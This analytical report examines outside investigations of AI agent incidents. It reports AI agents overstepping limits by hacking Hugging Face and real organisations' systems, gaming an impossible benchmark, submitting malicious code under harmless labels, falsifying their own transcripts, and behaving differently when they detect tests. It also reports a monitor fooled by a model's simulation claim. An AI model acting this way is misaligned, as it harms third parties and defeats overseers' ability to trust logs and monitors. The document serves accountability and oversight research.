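7. Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions closely resemble ones that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be hacked in the intended way, and the investigators found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. Other companies that use the benchmark need to know this. But the agreement excluded the corresponding questions about OpenAI, such as how training had produced the behaviour and whether the company's safeguards had worked. Readers therefore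 learn that a flawed benchmark contributed to the attack, but they cannot tell how much OpenAI's decisions contributed.

OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Hugging Face separately reported cutting off the agents that day, so OpenAI isn't the only source for the end date. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which is shorter than the agreed period, though nearly all the evidence comes from those seven days.

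Relevant events happened before and after these dates. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, and that they continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. One question METR had proposed was whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, but the agreement left it out.

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the scope and main terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators sent OpenAI six versions of their report between 1 and 21 August, and OpenAI replied with four rounds of comments or redactions. OpenAI drew on their work for its own report. The investigators did not see that report before both came out on 26 August, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

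### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The main evidence was transcripts, each recording a single agent's run, including its actions and chain of thought. OpenAI first supplied about 80 of them, along with part of the agents' message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and then, late on the last day of the first visit, all 1.2 million message board entries.

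OpenAI's staff had found these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. A security team would naturally start there, but a sample chosen this way cannot show how common the behaviour was.

On 3 August, the investigators proposed using a broader set of records. They also offered to proceed with the records they had, as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that the full records would take much longer to assemble.

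During the second visit, the investigators measured the gaps in their transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could find who had written only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages clearly about the attack and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back to study a much larger set.

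| Visit | Transcripts available | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 285 | The investigators did not know how complete the set was |
| 5 and 6 August | About 285 | Roughly 70% of the activity related to the attack |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | Slightly under 10% of the activity on the message board |

For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent in the test that had interacted with the main message board. The investigators repeated their check, and this time they traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set. With a sample that small, the true share of messages from agents outside the set could plausibly be as high as about 5%. Overall coverage was lower because many transcripts had lost some of the agent's activity.

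This check is a good model for other investigations because it uses one set of records to test another. OpenAI supplied both sets, and the investigators had no direct access to its systems. But the company would have had to alter both sets consistently to hide an agent, and nothing suggests that it did.

The extra records changed the findings. After the first visit, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. They did not learn until the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, but they bear directly on the question about concealment. The public would have received a much weaker answer to that question if the investigation had ended on 31 July as planned.

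Even the final set covers only agents that found the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most are missing from the analysis. The report can describe how agents behaved after they joined the group, but it explains little about why so many others never joined.

The end date also limits what the investigators could conclude about earlier events. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained enough control over the system hosting it that they could feasibly have edited or deleted messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had done so, but they had no transcripts from the days when tampering would have been easiest.

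### What the investigators could not check

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not run. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack, and that its own researchers had no access either. Deactivating the model had a clear safety rationale, but it meant that nobody could restart an agent from just before it joined the attack, change one detail and see whether it still joined.

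The conclusions about motives therefore rest on what the agents wrote at the time. The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI classifier tagged 97 of them as wanting information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records. Most agents had both tags, so the finding that interest in the scoring program mattered more depends on which motive the classifier labeled as primary. That was the scoring program for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators say they did not have time to inspect these classifications in detail.

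OpenAI also redacted some background on how it had trained and used the research model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. Even an unreleased model can affect a product indirectly, for instance by generating the product's training data, and the investigators had no mandate to look into this.

The public report could include only 30 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the passages they weren't sure they understood. The agents wrote in a clipped private jargon, so paraphrasing often required interpretation. The investigators warn that they may have misread one agent's plan, and they left out another passage because a paraphrase would have made it look clearer than it was. Readers usually can't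 check an interpretation against the original words.

The limit on excerpts matters more for claims about the agents' reasoning than for claims about their actions. Hugging Face has published its own timeline of the attack by hundreds of agents, so readers can accept that it happened without seeing quotations. But judging whether an agent "knew" it was doing something wrong depends heavily on the wording of its reasoning.

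The third difficulty was the volume of text. Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading. Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 70 transcripts a day. They gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis.

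GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used to analyze the transcripts, was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Its analysis contained ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent in the attack had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking label, and the analysis did not clearly identify this as deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review that finding, suggested that the first might have been too harsh because other agents had approved the change.

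Wijk and colleagues say that they did not notice any deliberate deception by the model but cannot rule it out. Such misreadings would affect the estimate of 700 attackers less than the finding that agents very rarely wrote about hiding from humans. An attack leaves fairly distinctive actions in a transcript, but a model that read the transcripts charitably would miss the very passages that contradict the finding about hiding. A model from another developer could have provided a useful second reading, perhaps an open-weight one running on OpenAI's own machines so that the transcripts never left the company.

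### Was the report independent?

Some readers thought OpenAI had too much control. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". The commenter pointed out that OpenAI could redact the text, and argued that it could have ended the arrangement, refused future access or stopped providing free use of its models. The commenter thought no other industry would call such a report independent.

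The criticism is right about OpenAI's power. Almost everything in the transcripts was non-public, so OpenAI's right to redact non-public information covered most of the evidence. The commenter's point about free model use seems weaker here, since the investigators spent the $400,000 on analysing OpenAI's own records and could not have used it to pay salaries. The comparison with other industries is also too sweeping. Meta could remove confidential information from the academics' papers on the 2020 election, and many people still regarded that research as independent, though imperfectly. But the Metropolitan Police and DeepMind gave their observers more freedom to publish than OpenAI did.

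According to the redaction summary statement, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI and the investigators tried to agree on wording that told readers when something had been removed, so the gaps are fairly easy to find. Most of the marked gaps protect intellectual property, such as how often the agents' computing environments reset, and the investigators did not think those details mattered for understanding the attack.

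I worry more about a less visible form of influence. The investigators say they also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Many of these edits probably improved the report, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems better. But a redaction statement covers only missing information, so readers can't use it to check whether a finding was moved from the front of the report to the back, or whether "serious" was changed to "notable". A list of changes, like METR's appendix comparing its two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report, would have helped.

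The investigators write in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This concern affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

The investigators also argue in favor of the arrangement and call the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI's own investigation was still under way when they arrived, so they could question researchers who were working on the incident and ask for records that nobody had yet assembled. OpenAI raised their limit on model use tenfold over the three visits and removed safety filters that had been blocking their analysis. An uninvited investigator would have had full freedom to publish, but only the public statements of OpenAI and Hugging Face to work with.

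OpenAI describes the work as a "third-party assessment" of model behaviour that informed its own analysis, and says that METR and Redwood would publish an independent report. It also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. In this account, METR and Redwood were among several sources of expertise for OpenAI's inquiry and also conducted a separate one. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second implies that they might publicly disagree with the company.

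The investigators' report was more informative than OpenAI's, at least about the agents. Fortune put its length at 91 pages, against 37 for OpenAI's. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz complained that the company's report contained essentially none of the models' own words. A day later, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he found the outside report far more revealing and more alarming. OpenAI had let the investigators publish material it had left out of its own report, which is decent evidence that it did not use its redaction right to hide everything embarrassing, although it can't show what else the transcripts contained.

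The work also gave legislators someone to question. METR's president testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September about the attack and similar incidents (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). According to Liu, the chairman said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to appear.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was planning an independent review with METR.

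By 9 September the two had signed an agreement, which Anthropic announced in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The table compares its terms with those at OpenAI. A dash means Anthropic's summary of the agreement does not cover the point.

| Term | OpenAI investigation | Anthropic investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days over three visits | Eight weeks, extendable if both sides agree |
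| Transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from one week | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed | Employees may share confidential information |
| Questions | Seven agreed questions | — |
| Company's own findings | Published on the same day | Published before METR's |
| Redaction | Any non-public information except scope and main terms | — |

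Anthropic's terms are better on time and scope. The company says it intends to give METR as long as METR thinks necessary, although an extension needs Anthropic's agreement. Access to transcripts from other periods would let METR investigate whether the incidents were part of a pattern, which the investigators at OpenAI could not do. Allowing employees to share confidential information also helps, because engineers who are unsure what they may say will usually say less.

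The job is also smaller. The four incidents in the assessment involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work by a single copy of Claude. People could study these closely in eight weeks without handing most of the reading to an AI model. The four do not include a further incident that Britain's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude.

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a group of test runs that their first search had missed. These contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further cases of similar severity. OpenAI's first selection of records was also badly incomplete, and the gap came to light because outsiders needed the data. Both companies might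 have found the missing material eventually, but preparing records for an outsider seems to be a useful check.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents, which is relevant to the OpenAI investigation. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the systems it attacked were part of a simulation. For the September assessment, researchers restarted the models from points within the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. They made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5, the model in the case that worried Anthropic most, that the internet connection was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

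Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, and that Anthropic itself should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. OpenAI's investigators had little evidence of the research model's motives beyond what that model wrote. Their account of those motives may well be right, but nobody has tested it in this way.

The same assessment supports their worry about using AI to read transcripts. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and extreme recklessness in a model's written reasoning. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. If a monitor built to catch misconduct can be misled this way, a general-purpose model summarising 1,300 transcripts probably can be too.

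Anthropic published the whole Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of that case against the record. They can't do this with OpenAI's 30 excerpts. Publishing one transcript is far easier than publishing 1,300, but readers would have learned more from a few complete transcripts of the Hugging Face attack than from excerpts of the same total length.

Anthropic also published its own explanation before METR could offer another. "Biased reasoning" and "recklessness" are Anthropic's terms, and METR will have to decide whether they fit. METR may have the most to add on the fourth incident, which Anthropic had examined only preliminarily.

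The value of the investigation will depend heavily on the publication terms. These cannot be inferred from Anthropic's other agreements with METR, because those agreements differ. Anthropic had a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but only a right to redact METR's assessment of research speed. With wide access to staff and transcripts, METR may learn far more about the Claude incidents than it can publish.

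Eight weeks from the announcement would have ended on 4 November. No METR report on the incidents appears to have come out by early December, possibly because the two sides extended the agreement, the work started after the announcement, or they are still exchanging drafts.

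## Does access by permission change what observers report?

Most of the hosts described so far could have turned observers away. When a host can refuse, bias can enter the public record at four points, even if every observer is honest.

| Where bias can enter | Example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Which hosts agree | Only hospitals that trust their AI tool admit researchers | A comparison with hosts that a regulator picks at random, or a list of everyone who refused or left |
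| Which questions the host allows | A platform lets researchers study users' habits but not its ranking system | A log of refused requests, or a comparison with the topics that independent researchers choose |
| How the observer words the findings | The data show a small benefit and the summary calls it "substantial" | A comparison of the data with the conclusions, or of successive drafts |
| What reaches the public | A company blocks the one critical report out of five | A public register of studies at their start, or confidential surveys of researchers |

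There have been too few embedded observers of AI for anyone to measure these biases directly. Medicine and social media research offer much larger samples, but researchers in those fields usually depended on a company for money or data rather than for entry to its offices.

### Company money and medical results

In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated the main review of this evidence, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. They gathered 75 papers, each comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

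The results are risk ratios, which compare how often something happens in two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
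| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The last row of the table is the most direct measure of biased wording, because it compares researchers' conclusions with their results.

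Nobody assigned sponsors to these studies at random, so the ratios cannot show how much of the difference sponsorship caused. A company may pay for a trial mainly when it has good reason to expect its drug to work. It may also compare the drug with a weak rival treatment. Sponsored studies were no worse on most standard checks of quality, and they did better at *blinding* (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment). Lundh and colleagues infer that sponsorship introduces a bias that the standard checks miss. They may well be right, but one would also expect equal quality if companies simply backed the more promising drugs.

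More recent figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena and colleagues, 2023) found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding (92%) and in 85 of 106 trials with mixed funding (80%). The comparison leaves out fully independent research, since both groups had some industry money.

Researchers who measure smaller benefits can also draw more favourable conclusions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers animal experiments on statins, a group of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Independent researchers measured larger benefits, but 18 of 19 sponsored studies had favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. Chance could explain the difference in conclusions. Still, someone who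 read only the conclusions would probably have guessed that the sponsored studies had found the larger benefits.

These numbers don't apply directly to an evaluator such as METR, which takes no fee from the companies it assesses. The hope of being invited back may influence reports less than money does, or more if only a few companies have anything worth studying.

### What happens to unwelcome findings

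In surveys, researchers can report pressure that leaves no trace in a published paper. McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, contacted researchers behind 208 published trials of ways to change health behaviours such as smoking and diet. Half of them responded. Of the 98 who answered questions about suppression, 18 said that a funder had done at least one of seven things, such as delaying the findings, asking for different conclusions or trying to discredit the team. The most common, reported by 9%, was a funder's reluctance to publish an unfavourable result.

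The true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 59%, depending on what happened to the researchers who didn't respond. The survey also started from published trials, so it missed any study that a funder had stopped completely.

None of the complaints came from researchers whose only funder was a company or a charity. The rate was highest, at 28%, among trials funded by government bodies other than dedicated research agencies. The numbers are far too small to exonerate industry, but they are a reason not to assume that a police force or a public hospital will tolerate bad news better than a company. McCrabb and colleagues also cite a 2015 survey of Canadian government scientists, in which 24% said that someone had asked them in the previous five years to leave findings out of a report.

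Companies have tried to suppress research. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* reports that the drug company Boots tried to stop University of California researchers from publishing evidence that its thyroid drug Synthroid worked no better than cheaper generic versions. In a survey from around that time, 20% of more than 2,000 academic life scientists had delayed a publication by over six months. Of those who had, 28% (about 6% of everyone surveyed) did so to slow the spread of undesired results. That 6% includes scientists who held back their own work as well as those whose sponsors insisted.

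A missing report is only weak evidence of pressure. *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?* (Song, Loke and Hooper, 2014) reviewed 54 surveys and found that researchers had never submitted most of their unpublished studies to a journal, with a median share of 85%. Some researchers may have expected a sponsor to object, but others may have run out of time. An outsider likewise can't tell whether an embedded observer's report is late because of pressure or lack of time.

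### Which questions researchers ask about platforms

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of the papers, it found authors whom Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had employed, funded or collaborated with during the three to five years that the journals' disclosure policies cover. Readers could have identified such a tie from the paper itself in only 20%.

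Editors with recent industry ties also handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published papers mentioned this. The team estimates that about 80% of the papers had an industry tie through an author, editor or reviewer. For anonymous reviewers, the estimate relies on rates among 82 reviewers who agreed to be named.

An industry tie does not prove bias, since under the team's definition, a grant from Google counts even if the paper is about Facebook. More usefully, the team found that ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms themselves work. If ties were unrelated to what researchers studied, they should be about equally common in every area.

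The team cannot say why. Companies may have steered researchers towards studying users' mistakes, or supported researchers who already did. Platforms may also have refused data to researchers who wanted to study ranking systems, which would be the clearest case of permission changing what researchers report. A log of refused requests could help separate these explanations, but no platform appears to publish one.

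A company can influence a field without interfering in anyone's work, by supporting scientists whose methods already suit it. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this *industrial selection* in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. A host could do the same by inviting an observer who is excellent at testing models but has never examined how a company makes decisions. The observer would be free to report everything they found, but would be unlikely to find a problem in how the host makes decisions.

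The same article gives an example from the experiments on Meta's users during the 2020 election, in which leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. Taken alone, the result was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.015. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 1.5% of the time. After the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value was 0.076, and they did not count the result as significant. Meta had earlier published research on its own benefits for well-being that accepted p-values up to 0.1.

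Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. But if possible harms have to pass a stricter test than possible benefits, the published research will make the platform look better than it is.

### How a silent exit changes the numbers

Silent exits could make a report on an industry understate how common a weakness is. In an invented example, an evaluator assesses ten companies and finds a serious weakness in three. Each of those three then has a 50% chance of withdrawing, while the other seven stay. On average, 8.5 companies remain, 1.5 of them with the weakness, so about 18% of the companies in the report have it, compared with 30% of those assessed.

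The published figure in any single exercise could be much further off than the average suggests.

| Weak companies that leave | Probability | Companies in the report | Share with the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 8 | 10 | 30% |
| 1 | 3 in 8 | 9 | 22% |
| 2 | 3 in 8 | 8 | 13% |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 7 | 0% |

There is a one in eight chance that the public reads seven clean assessments and concludes that the problem does not exist, even though the evaluator knows that it does and has promised not to say so.

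The distortion arises because companies with the weakness leave more often than sound ones. If the seven sound companies also left half the time, the report would cover fewer companies, but the share with the weakness would still average 30%. When companies can leave therefore matters, and METR's pilot let them leave after reading their private assessments.

Readers could recover much of the lost information if the evaluator reported how many companies started. If ten started, eight finished and one of the eight has the weakness, then between one and three of the ten have it. That range of 10 to 30% is wide, but it contains the true figure. The evaluator doesn't have to name the two companies that left.

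Companies that refuse at the outset create the same bias, and counting the companies that started an evaluation doesn't correct it. An evaluator can publish a list of every company it invited, but it won't know what it would have found at the ones that refused.

### Inspectors inside banks and nuclear plants

Government inspectors do not need a host's permission, so their record helps show how working closely with a host affects what observers report, apart from the need for permission. The usual worry is *regulatory capture*. *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, defines this as a regulator serving private interests at the public's expense. Inspectors may rely on a bank they inspect for information, come to share its staff's outlook, or hope to work there one day.

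After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned an outside review of its bank supervision from David Beim, a finance professor. Beim found that supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks", according to a ProPublica investigation republished by Common Dreams (2014). One supervisor had told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

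The quotation is only one person's impression. The best comparison of inspectors is *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012). State and federal supervisors take turns examining many US banks on a fixed schedule, so both judge the same banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. Differences between banks cannot explain this, so the choice of inspector affects the report. This difference doesn't prove capture, since state supervisors may have had fewer resources or different priorities.

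Other research suggests that distance between supervisors and banks is worse than closeness. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) studied a US regulator's closure of some of its field offices. Banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same area. If the banks had thoroughly captured their local inspectors, closing the offices should have made little difference.

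Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, studied 25,245 inspections of US bank holding companies. They predicted each new rating from public financial data and earlier ratings, and these predictions explained 70 to 80% of the variation in ratings. Examiners' ratings differed more from the predictions when the examiners visited in person or worked within 50 miles of the bank. The researchers take this as a sign that examiners learn things on site that the public data do not contain.

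The effect is small. An on-site visit increased the average departure from the public data by about 12%. A larger departure doesn't necessarily mean a better judgment, because a captured examiner would also depart from the data, in the bank's favour. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that some examiners were consistently more lenient than others, and that unexpectedly lenient ratings were followed by more bad loans.

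Overall, research on banks gives limited support to the fear of capture. Hirtle and Kovner (2020), in *Bank Supervision*, reviewed the literature and found mixed evidence, though recent studies suggest that capture may be fairly unimportant in American and European bank supervision. They work for the New York Fed, which Beim criticised, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the evidence from the closed field offices supports it.

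### The case for invited observers

A slightly biased invited observer may still inform the public much better than an independent one who sees almost nothing. Hosts know which logs are unreliable, which safeguards staff ignore, and which internal study contains the answer an observer needs. METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report only because Anthropic supplied both.

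Trust also affects what people tell observers. According to Bloomberg News, the New York Fed review found that examiners relied on good relationships with bankers and often thought a "non-confrontational style" helped them. Beim saw this as part of the problem, but the examiners' view was reasonable. An engineer who expects to be quoted in a lawsuit has good reason to answer narrowly or let a lawyer answer.

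Access without the host's goodwill has often produced less than access by permission. Facebook closed the accounts of the New York University team that collected its ads, and Europe's legal route to non-public platform data had led to no approved applications by mid-September 2026. Researchers who work without permission also have biases. They tend to study companies they already suspect, and harsh findings usually get more attention than reassuring ones.

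Invited observers have also published findings that embarrassed their hosts. Fussey and Murray told the Metropolitan Police that a court might find its trials unlawful. Facebook asked Wagner to observe its election research, and he called the research "independence by permission" in *Science*. METR wrote that one of Anthropic's reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic invited METR back.

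These cases show that observers can report critically even when their access depends on permission. They can't show how often observers are prevented from doing so, because successfully vetoed findings don't become public. METR has acknowledged dropping some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing an observer's closeness to the host with the host's control over the observer. The bank studies suggest that inspectors learn more when they are close to the host, and those inspectors could get close without letting the bank choose them, pay them directly or edit their findings. A host that admits observers voluntarily usually keeps some control over them, and the arguments for closeness do little to justify that control.

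### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with high pollution potential must have an outside audit every year, and normally each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They made four changes:

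- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the normal system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The changes cut these false reports by 80%, and the plants then polluted less. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so their incentives seem to have mattered more than their character.

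Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so nobody knows whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat measurements. The experiment also had two advantages over a voluntary AI assessment: plants could not refuse an audit, and a technician could measure the same chimney again a few weeks later. An evaluator's judgment that a company's monitoring is weak is much harder to check that way.

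State and federal supervisors rated the same banks very differently, which gives some support for using a second inspector from a different organisation. Such a disagreement shows where to look more closely, though not who is right.

Disclosure rules look weak when no one checks compliance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 42% of the 227 social media papers whose authors declared no competing interests had ties covered by the journals' rules.

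Rotating inspectors before they grow too close to a host is popular but has less evidence behind it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets resident inspectors stay at a plant for at most seven years and discourages them from socialising with its staff (NRC, 2022). GAO has urged the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another US bank regulator, to adopt further rotation requirements (American Banker, *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*).

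Rotation may also waste knowledge. In *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025) found that doubling nuclear inspectors' experience was associated with a 0.3 percentage point rise in plant staff's emergency training scores. The gain is small, and inspectors who move to another plant keep their general experience, so the finding is a reason to be cautious about very short postings but not to reject rotation.

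Better records could plausibly help because they would let someone else discover that an inspector had softened a finding, though they would not stop the inspector from doing so. GAO found that examination teams at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest US national banks, did not have to record the deliberations behind major decisions and had to delete drafts of key documents. The OCC agreed with only one of GAO's nine recommendations.

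Many North American universities now reject contracts that let a sponsor suppress results, and allow only short publication delays to protect confidential information or prepare patents. Such a rule addresses the kind of pressure Boots applied, but it does not help if the sponsor chooses a different university.

Announcing how many hosts started an assessment would reduce the distortion from silent exits, as the invented example shows, and would take almost no effort. But some companies might refuse to join if the public could work out that a company had left, and no evaluator has yet tested how many would.

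## What terms should observers of frontier AI deployments have, and who should secure them?

Until recently, AI companies mostly set their own terms for outside evaluators or negotiated them one visit at a time. Since late 2025, evaluators and academics have proposed common terms, and legislators in Europe and the US have put a few into law. Many of the detailed proposals come from organisations that evaluate models for a living. They know what was missing on earlier visits, but they would also receive the access they recommend.

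### How far into the model?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed scheme for access to a model. With *black-box access*, an evaluator can question the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its chain of thought. *Grey-box access* adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator *fine-tune* the model (train it further on chosen examples). With *white-box access*, the evaluator can read and change the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer.

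The scheme combines these kinds of access with information and time to form three access levels (AL).

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusals or safety filters | Basic facts about training data and internal tests, and more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
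| AL2 | Grey-box | Also how the company ran its own tests and set up the deployed system | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Cases where the decision to deploy depends on the result |

Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 10,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and would need to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see the probability the model assigns to each word can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear, if they know which answer to look for.

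Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives another reason for such access. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and may behave better as a result. In experiments on OpenAI's o3 model, researchers edited the model's written reasoning, which outsiders with ordinary black-box access cannot do. Removing passages in which o3 suspected a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

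A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic's researchers examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. An evaluator who could read only the chain of thought would have missed most of this awareness.

Apollo Research therefore wants parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what a company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it or that something else works as well. A parity rule wouldn't have to be rewritten whenever a company invents a new technique. But it would give outsiders little access at a company that does little internal testing.

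As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought AL2 was clearly within reach for frontier companies, but they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model. Time often limited evaluators more than access did. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025, and more documents are little help without time to read them. Even a complete description of the training data may not reveal a hidden behaviour that shows up in the model's activations.

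These levels suit testing a model better than observing a deployment. None includes interviews with staff, so an evaluator could study every activation without learning whether anyone reads the alerts from the company's monitors.

### What an observer of a deployment needs

METR published a framework for investigating AI agent incidents on 28 July 2026, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions. One covers what happened, including which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The other covers causes, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned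 fix would deal with the cause.

To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. METR also asks for complete transcripts or the environments the agents worked in, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper investigation, it suggests *ablation tests*, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. The investigators at OpenAI got transcripts and interviews but could not run the main model or examine how training had produced its behaviour.

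Ablation is the hardest of these requests to grant, because retraining a large model can be very expensive. A company could reasonably offer the test on a smaller model first. METR accepts that a full investigation may take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

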